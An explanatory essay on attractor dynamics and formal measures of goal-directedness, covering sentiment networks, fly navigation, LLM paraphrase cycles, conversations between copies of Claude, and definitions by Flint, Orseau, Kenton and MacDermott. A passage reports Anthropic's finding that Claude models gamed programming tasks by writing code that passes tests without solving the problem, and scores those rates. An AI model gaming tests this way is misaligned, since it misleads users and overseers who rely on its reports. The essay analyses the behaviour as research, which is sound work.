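Some networks store a quantity instead of a choice. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) describes an approximate line attractor, a line of nearly fixed states, in networks that judge whether a piece of writing is favourable. Favourable words push the activity one way along the line and unfavourable words push it the other, so its position is a running total of the evidence.

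A disturbance off the line dies away, but a push along it persists almost unchanged, as with the ball in the level gutter. To hold a total, the network has to multiply a displacement along the line by a number very close to 1 at each word. A multiplier of 0.99 leaves 37 per cent of a word's effect a hundred words later, while 0.9 leaves almost none. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found a multiplier very close to 1 in a network trained on a simplified version of the task. In the same network, "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" affected the next four, both through activity that faded after the modifier had passed.

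*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that a network sorting text into more than two categories needs a larger attractor, with one dimension fewer than the number of categories, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) models the surfaces that extend from a network's steady states and attract its activity. The resulting equations describe how that activity changes as well as where it settles. Neither paper gives the attractors a new role, and in the sorting networks they still hold the evidence gathered so far.

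### Networks that settle on an answer

Some recent models produce an answer by letting an internal state settle. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes several that repeatedly apply the same block of a network to an internal state. One of them, FPRM, stops when the state reaches a fixed point. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model so that each problem has its own attractors and the stable ones correspond to solutions. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) define a model's output as the equilibrium of its loop and use a numerical solver to find it without running every step.

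An old method for finding square roots works in much the same way:

next x = ½ (x + a/x)

If a is 2, starting at 1 gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142, which is the square root of 2 to four decimal places. Starting at 10 leads to the same value in six steps. If a is 3, the attractor moves to 1.732. Every step has to use the problem, because if the problem affected only the starting point, every problem would have the same answer. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's model, an earlier part handles this by making a first guess, which is used both as the starting point and as an input to every step.

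A model that stops at a fixed point does make a comparison, because it has to check whether its state is still changing, but it compares that state with the previous one and not with the correct answer. If someone types 2.1 instead of 2, the square-root method converges just as stably to 1.449 and passes the same check. These models can therefore recover from a disturbance to their internal state but cannot detect that they have solved the wrong problem.

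### Fact, reference value or joint behaviour

The same attractor can be a memory in one device and a goal in another. Suppose someone connects the one-unit network to a lamp that lights when h is positive. The lamp then shows whether the last strong input was positive or negative, and covering the lamp has no effect on the network.

Now suppose the unit replaces the dial on the powered cart with integral action, so that h sets the cart's reference value in metres. When h is 0.96, the cart drives to 0.96 m and returns there if someone shoves it. If a strong negative input switches the unit, the cart drives to −0.96 m and holds that position. The unit has the same equation and attractors in both devices, so no one could identify the device from a fixed-point analysis of the unit alone.

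An attractor may also exist only in the joint behaviour of a network and its environment, as with Braitenberg's vehicle, which ends up facing the lamp although no part of it stores that direction. Analysing the network with its inputs held constant would miss this attractor. Three interventions help to separate the cases. An experimenter can briefly push the hidden state (the activity of the network's internal units), move the fixed point, or disturb the world outside:

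| Role of the attractor | Push the hidden state | Move the fixed point | Disturb the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a fact | The state recovers or switches to another memory | The network reports something different | Nothing restores the thing reported |
| Stores a reference value | Behaviour changes briefly, unless the state switches | Behaviour moves to a new target and stays there | The network compensates |
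| Exists only jointly | Any recovery depends on feedback from the environment | The network alone has no such point to move | The pair may compensate, but not if the inputs are frozen |

By these tests, the sentiment networks store facts. Pushing a network's activity along its line attractor changes its sentiment classification, but the network cannot change the text to match that classification.

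Moving a fixed point can mislead an experimenter, though, because a controller also changes its behaviour when someone alters its reading of its own state. The standard example of a ring attractor, found in the fruit fly's brain, illustrates the difficulty. It is a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring, and it moves round as the fly turns.

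In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues rotated the bump in flies walking on a steady bearing. The flies turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been. The rotation had given them a false reading of their heading, and they corrected for it instead of adopting the bump's new position as a target.

Five years later Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated a different group of neurons, which signals the direction the fly is keeping to. The flies then walked in directions the experimenters had chosen. The two signals have opposite effects on the fly's turn. If the heading signal shifts 30 degrees to the left, a controller turns the fly about 30 degrees to the right. If the goal signal shifts 30 degrees to the left, the fly should turn left.

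Together these experiments are strong evidence that a fly compares its heading with a stored reference value. They don't establish that an attractor holds the value, because another part of the brain could be supplying it continuously.

### Paraphrases that alternate

If someone feeds a language model's output back in as its next input, the text becomes the state of a dynamical system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* by asking models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds.

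The models soon alternated between two versions of the wording instead of moving further from the original. In one series by GPT-4o-mini, the eighth paraphrase of a sentence about the filibuster used different words for nearly everything in the seventh, but the ninth repeated the seventh with only "a majority of 51 senators" changed to "a simple majority of 51 senators".

Wang and colleagues measured this with a score:

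τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that must be edited to turn one text into the other. The score is 1 if every text exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. For English sentences, it was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68 in one of the tests, so texts that differed that much would score 0.32.

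The alternation was hard to break. It continued when Wang and colleagues changed the prompt at random in each round, and when they rotated between four models. They also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62.

This isn't good evidence of compensation, although it looks like persistence. If two wordings are each the likeliest paraphrase of the other, the model will alternate between them without detecting any disturbance to the text. An inserted synonym disappears because the model is more likely to produce the more common word, whether or not that word was there before. The score also compares each text only with the one two rounds earlier, so it can't distinguish a return to the old pair from settling into a new one. A better test of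 equifinality would start from several human paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all reach the same pair.

Another result supports the simpler reading. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the next one to differ from both it and the current version, the cycle grew from two texts to three. The instruction ruled out the last two wordings, so the nearest likely wording was the one from three rounds before. The task explains the cycle's length, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to keep the cycle at a particular length.

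The procedure also encouraged convergence. In each round Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the one the model rated most probable. Choosing among the candidates at random reduced the repetition.

### Copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the best-known attractor in language models. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". They analysed 200 of these 30-turn conversations.

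In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then moved on to effusive gratitude. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, on average 96 times, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had arisen without intentional training for it.

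Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90 per cent of conversations went through the whole sequence to the symbolic ending. The system card gives that percentage only for the turn to philosophy, and reports the spiritual themes at the end in "most" conversations.

The conversations converged from different opening prompts. In automated safety tests, where the model had a particular task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions, including one that began with a plan for a criminal network. So the basin of attraction is wide, though most of the test conversations stayed outside it.

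Positive feedback could produce all this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations with repeatedly asking an AI to copy its own picture, which turns a slight bias into a caricature. If each reply is 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth is about 16 times as effusive as the first. The growth stops when there is no stronger way to express the feeling, and both copies then keep repeating the strongest expression. On this account the copies amplify whatever tendency they started with until something limits it, rather than reducing their distance from a chosen end.

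In one of Anthropic's variations, the copies could end the conversation, and they did so after about seven turns, usually after some philosophy and thanks but before any spiritual exchange. This counts against the view that they were pursuing bliss, because a system with that goal should have kept going. The evidence isn't conclusive, because offering a way to end a conversation may itself suggest ending it.

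The end state has also changed from one version of Claude to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 32 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in bliss, and that this ending disappeared from the 4.5 models onwards. Conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 dwindled to single emojis 66 per cent of the time. Conversations between copies of Mythos Preview ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the copies couldn't finish 55 per cent of the time.

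Changing the model replaces the whole network, much like replacing the dish that the ball rolls in. These differences therefore don't show that any version stores its end state as a separate value that someone could adjust.

The circular discussions might still involve a different kind of goal. If the copies were trying to end the conversation but the experiment required another turn, they would keep saying goodbye, much as the cart keeps pushing against a wall. The loop would then be the result of a blocked goal, not the goal itself. A simple check would be to let Mythos Preview end the conversation, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

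### Pushing a conversation off course

Conversations between copies of other models end differently. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, each started from one of five opening prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and keep refining them. When the opening prompt told them to talk about climbing, they began normally but finished by repeating two short lines about how gyms grade their routes.

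The author then tried to prevent the usual ending with a system prompt, standing instructions to the model, that asked for natural conversation and forbade frameworks, protocols, decision trees, code and several other things. The copies complied in the first turns, but by turn 22 one was asking the other to pick two words from a list so that it could choose a ten-minute task. The conversation ended with a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

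This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing for compensation. The instructions discouraged the usual ending, and the conversation drifted back towards it in a form that avoided some of the forbidden features. But the instructions came only once, at the start, and their influence may have weakened as the conversation grew. A model that tends to offer options and narrow them down would also produce something like a decision tree without aiming at one. Three runs that combined the instructions with the climbing topic all stayed on climbing, although the discussion became very technical.

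The same post followed OLMo, an open model, through its training. At one stage, every conversation fell into word-for-word repetition. Conversations were varied at a later stage, and later still four out of five ended in brief, meditative exchanges. OLMo never developed one characteristic ending, so copies of a model can repeat themselves without sharing an attractor across conversations.

To test what happens when different models talk to each other, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They used a program to convert each response into 384 numbers representing its content and style. When each model talked to a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region of the space defined by these numbers, then moved towards a region characteristic of that model.

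Their numerical test of this separation is weaker than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average squared distance always equals

spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

so the ratio can't fall below 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and five of the eight models scored about 2 or less. The repeated runs that returned to similar regions are better evidence. So are the differences in style. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next model scored 0.12.

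Ko and Geiping then measured how far each model moved towards its partner. A value of 0 means the model ended where it does when paired with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended where its partner does when paired with a copy of the partner. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models also commented more on the conversation when paired with Haiku.

These values probably overstate the influence. A model's endpoint varies between runs, and if one run lands far from the average, the next tends to land closer to the average. The line to the partner's endpoint usually points partly in that direction, so the measure would be above 0 even if neither model influenced the other. Repeating the conversations between identical copies would show how far above 0 it would be.

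Even if Haiku is harder to move, resistance alone doesn't make its usual style a goal, since a steep dish also resists a push better than a shallow one. To look for compensation, an experimenter could pair Haiku with a scripted partner that never comments on the conversation. If Haiku merely settles, it should either continue in its usual style or gradually adopt its partner's. If it has the goal of getting its partner to reflect on the conversation, it should try other approaches when one fails.

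The end states found by running a model through many different conversations depend partly on which conversations are chosen. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) found a "sensual" cluster in DeepSeek V3 but traced it to the input conversations, about a fifth of which were close to pornographic. Bricknell warns that the clusters don't accurately represent the model's possible attractors.

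### When a model works towards a result

Language models can show better evidence of pursuing an end when they have a task and can see the results of their actions. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 programming tasks that it couldn't properly complete, for example because the test of its code contained a bug. Gaming such a task can mean writing code that passes the test without solving the problem. An automated classifier judged that the model had gamed 51 per cent of the tasks. When Anthropic told the model not to game the tasks, the figure fell to 19 per cent.

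When these models met an obstacle, they often took another route to a result that looked like success. The instruction also changed what they did, although it had almost no effect on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gamed 78 per cent of the tasks without it and 80 per cent with it. Training could have produced a fixed habit of writing code that games the task whenever the task is difficult, so the percentages alone don't establish that the model was comparing its results with a target.

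An experimenter could also use a false reading here, without having to find an attractor in the network. The experimenter could let the model write code that fails its test but alter the report to say that the code passed, then do the reverse with code that works. If the model stops after the false pass and keeps revising after the false failure, its work depends on the reported result. If it also changes its approach when its first revision doesn't alter the report, and stops once the report says that the code passed, that would be good evidence that it is controlling the report.

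## How do formal measures of goal-directedness classify a ball in a bowl?

AI researchers have proposed formal definitions of goal-directedness, partly because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous. Four of the main definitions give conflicting results for a ball in a bowl, and one gives the ball a higher score than it gives a trained robot.

We can compare the measures on three systems: the ball in thick oil, a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room is below 20 degrees, and a robot whose program was trained by reinforcement learning to drive to a charger. The robot starts in the middle of a corridor, and its camera shows which end the charger is at. We assume that it picks the right direction 98 per cent of the time and that its program no longer changes.

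### Convergence from many starts

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The definition doesn't require any part of the system to do the optimising. Flint accepts that it is very close to the definition of a dynamical system with attractors, and explicitly counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system. The heated room and the robot in its corridor also meet the definition.

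Flint's definition excludes a set of moving billiard balls, because moving one of them changes where they all stop. It excludes a capped bottle of water, because a molecule placed outside doesn't come back. It also excludes a satellite, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. That exclusion is right, for the same reason that the frictionless ball isn't equifinal, but later in the essay Flint gives a satellite as an example of an attractor that loops.

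Flint ranks optimising systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand. A robot moving a ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together rank above the ball alone. Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target that it would reach just as reliably. Changing a few memory cells can do this to a robot or digital thermostat that stores its target there, but no such change will make a ball settle elsewhere in its valley. This test is close to requiring an adjustable reference value, but Flint uses it to compare optimising systems, not to decide what counts as one.

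The classification also depends on how we measure the size of a set. The universe drifts towards disorder, but Flint says that it is at most an extremely weak optimising system because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, which makes the target set hardly smaller than the basin. The same reasoning would exclude the ball. Of all the ways to divide a fixed amount of energy between the ball and the oil's molecules, nearly all have the ball at the bottom and the oil slightly warmer. The ball qualifies only if we count its own positions and velocities and ignore the oil, as Samengo's observer does.

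### Agent or device?

Flint's definition doesn't depend on whether another explanation of the behaviour would be better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use that comparison as their test in *Agents and Devices*. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physics and explaining it as if it had beliefs and desires.

An observer records what a system senses and does, then works out how probable that record is on two sets of hypotheses. A device turns inputs directly into outputs. An agent picks the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. If M_d is the probability of the record averaged over the devices, M_g is the same for the agents, and both explanations start out equally likely, then

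P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move based on the previous move and what lay directly ahead, while their agents headed for one of the balloons. A path that circled for 25 steps had a probability of about 4 in a billion of coming from an agent. A path straight to a balloon favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. Even a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classified as an agent's.

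The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. In one example, a path led towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The path favoured a device over an agent by about a trillion to 1 when the hypothesised agents had to keep a single goal, but it favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 when they could switch goals.

The ball's classification is just as sensitive. Suppose an observer records only whether the ball is moving left or right, at 25 moments during a descent from each side. A device's direction depends on which side of the bowl it is on, and an agent's only candidate goal is the bottom. By the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, the record has a probability of 1/51 if the ball is an agent and 1/26 × 1/26 = 1/676 if it is a device, which gives a 93 per cent probability that the ball is an agent. The record is less probable for a device because a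 separate rule has to be learned for each side, while a single goal covers both.

A thermostat that makes the right choice 25 times in a cold room and 25 times in a warm one also scores 93 per cent. The robot, with one mistake in 50 runs, scores 87 per cent.

If the devices instead respond to the slope, so that one rule covers both sides, the ball's figure falls to 50 per cent. Adding three more candidate goals, all beyond the rim, lowers it to about 20 per cent, because the agent hypothesis then divides its probability among more goals. A record of the ball's speed would count further against a goal, because "reach the bottom" doesn't explain why the ball slows as it approaches, whereas the equation of motion does. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone, since wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola.

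They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A system that only reacts can still clearly count as an agent. For example, one part of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, chooses strong moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description would be mostly a long list of weights, but the goal-based description, "it wants to win", is short.

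### Reversing the effect of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) objects that this method uses only a system's actual behavior, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might be classified as trying to stop the water. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

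In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Now reverse the effect of the choice by lowering p to 0.25. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that has learned about the new floor should choose left. It needs the chance to learn, so the experimenter has to keep the new floor for many trials and measure the policy once it has settled.

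Two more changes show what the mouse is after. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it should also stop adjusting to the position of the cheese. If it kept adjusting, the cause would be something other than the consequences of its choice.

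An experimenter can apply this test to the ball by marking the table under the centre of the dish and releasing the ball 10 cm to the right of the mark. For each centimetre the ball rolls left in the dish, a slow motor slides the dish 2 cm to the right, so rolling left carries the ball away from the mark. The ball fails the test because it still rolls downhill and finishes about 20 cm from the mark, however often the experimenter repeats the trial.

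Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent either. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on at 17 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Designers who had known about the cooler would have wired the switch the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

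The same distinction applies to trained programs. If someone swaps the wires to the robot's motors so that left and right are reversed, it will drive away from the charger on most runs. Retraining it with the swapped wires should produce a program that compensates, so the training process passes the test but the frozen program doesn't. Evolution can compensate in the same way as retraining. Beer's simulated agent would move away from circles if someone swapped its motors, but a new evolutionary search with the motors swapped should find wiring that works.

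Like a thermostat, a bowl can have a maker. A potter who wanted marbles to collect in the middle would make a dome instead if marbles rolled uphill. By the same reasoning, the ball, bowl and potter together are an agent, while a ball in a natural hollow is not. If the creation process counts, the criterion separates manufactured objects from natural ones. If it doesn't count, the thermostat falls in the same class as the ball, even though warming its sensor with a candle shows that it has a working feedback loop, which the ball lacks.

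The criterion therefore tests for adaptation to consequences, which is more than control requires. Some individual systems pass without help from a maker. For example, a person soon adjusts when their computer mouse suddenly moves the pointer backwards, and engineers can build a controller that reverses its output when its error keeps growing.

Language models are harder to classify because they can learn from earlier attempts in a conversation while their weights stay fixed. Suppose someone swaps two commands and the model adjusts after a few tries. If each try counts as a separate trial, the model passes the test. If the whole conversation counts as one trial, it fails, because its policy already includes how it responds to failures and so hasn't changed.

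The experimenter must also choose the variables beforehand and be able to change how each one responds to the others. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables are chosen. For example, if the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position is labelled as what the mouse values instead.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To compute it, one first chooses a decision variable, its options, what it can depend on, and a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. MEG is how much better one can predict the decisions by assuming that they serve U than by assuming that they are random.

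An unskilled agent may still have a goal, so the measure allows for every level of success. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it takes the policy that achieves it with the most randomness. It then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π* ranges over those most-random policies, π*(D) is the probability it gives to the decision D in the circumstances, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what happens under π. For a single choice between two options, a system that is right with probability a, whichever option is right, scores

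log 2 + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a)

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores the maximum, 0.69. The robot, at 98 per cent, scores 0.60.

If we treat the ball's direction when released as a decision between left and right, and U rewards moving towards the bottom, the ball scores 0.69. It scores higher than the robot because it always moves towards the bottom. MEG compares the goal only with random choice, and a ball on a slope is much easier to predict than a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that we may ascribe goals where doing so helps us to predict behaviour. The equation of motion predicts the ball even better than the goal does, but MEG doesn't compare the two. If the modeller allows the ball only one direction on each side of the bowl, its score is zero.

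The measure also does not distinguish between consistently achieving a goal and consistently failing at it. The ball scores 0.69 for the goal of getting as far from the bottom as possible, because a system that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this could be fixed by making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

Scores also add up over decisions, so a thermostat that checks the room every minute could score 998 in a day if exactly one setting is best each time. When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of candidate functions. Enlarging the class can therefore never lower the result, which matters because one pattern of behaviour can fit many objectives.

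| Measure | Ball | Thermostat | Trained robot | What someone must choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Optimising system | Optimising system | Optimising system | Which variables to track and how to measure the size of a set |
| Orseau and colleagues | 93% agent from direction alone; device if speeds count | 93% from its choices; borderline on their informal account | 87% agent | Candidate goals, candidate devices and their prior probabilities |
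| Kenton and colleagues | Fails alone; passes with a potter | Fails alone; passes with its designers | Fails once frozen; passes with its training | The variables, and which changes the system can adapt to |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 | The decision, its options and the utility function |

### Scores for language models

Anthropic's 2025 figures for gamed programming tasks can be converted into MEG scores by treating each task as a choice between gaming it and not gaming it, with a utility function that rewards not gaming. When instructed not to game the tasks, Claude Opus 4 gamed them 19 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 0.21, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed them 80 per cent of the time, which gives 0.19. The scores are almost equal although Opus 4 mostly complied and Sonnet 3.7 mostly didn't. The proposed minus sign would change Sonnet 3.7's score to −0.19.

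Without the instruction, Opus 4 gamed tasks 51 per cent of the time and scores almost zero, as a coin toss would. But if it always gamed some tasks and never gamed others, a utility function that distinguished between them would give a much higher score.

A low score may also mean that a model lacks the skill to reach its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes how Tom Everitt and colleagues account for this. Everitt's team first estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, then compares its behaviour on the full task with the best it could do with those abilities. In 2025 they tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that most were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

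*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. After standard capability tests, the researchers change the agent's environment in controlled ways and give the agent tasks with several goals. These further tests can show whether success carries over to new conditions, which a score from one setting can't. They would also test the causal criterion if they reversed the effect of an action.

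### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it. Okasha has similar doubts about biology, but theirs are about the measurements themselves.

Part of their case is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. Experimenters can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread, but they can always divide the remaining ones more finely. This limits their ability to identify a single goal, but they can still test whether the mouse would run to bread.

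One proposed counterexample to MEG is a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. Every policy is optimal for the goal of reaching the black hole, so random wandering looks like pursuit. But every policy also earns the same utility, so the most random one is a coin toss, and the MEG score is zero. That seems right, since the mouse's movements provide no evidence about whether it is pursuing the black hole.

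The example of two mice racing for one piece of cheese is harder to deal with. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This could make a measure unusable in practice, but it does not necessarily make the result depend on who calculates it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

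The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts any set of points, so anyone could run it on examples of both tasks and see which it does better. If it does equally well on both, the difference between the two "goals" doesn't matter to its behaviour. If it does better on one, the information is in the weights and the classifiers failed to extract it. Interventions can also succeed where a passive probe fails, as they did in the fly's heading system.

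Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that these measures are useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) give a stronger reply in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*. They imagine a scientist who has no concept of a goal or a belief. She studies a small blob on a floor below two chutes, 10 cm apart, with a line halfway between them. In each trial a ball-bearing drops through one chute, and she knows in advance which. In more than 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under that chute within five seconds.

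She doesn't know how the blob works, but she can predict where it will be after three seconds. If it never moves faster than 2 cm per second, it must be within 4 cm of the correct chute with two seconds left, so it is already on that chute's side of the line. She has used the end state to predict an earlier one, which is what explaining something by its goal means here. If she also learns what can and can't influence the blob, she can predict more by asking what it would do in an imagined world, which may differ from the real one and plays the part of a belief.

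Someone who had often seen the ball settle but had never seen the dish could reason about it in the same way. Once she had measured the dish's slope, she could predict the ball's whole path from its starting point without using the end state. So the usefulness of a goal depends on what the observer knows, as Rajcic and Søgaard say. Two observers with the same evidence and hypotheses would still calculate the same probability, so this dependence isn't arbitrary. Some results also don't depend on how the system is described. For example, people who disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent can still agree that it keeps the cooler running in a cold room.
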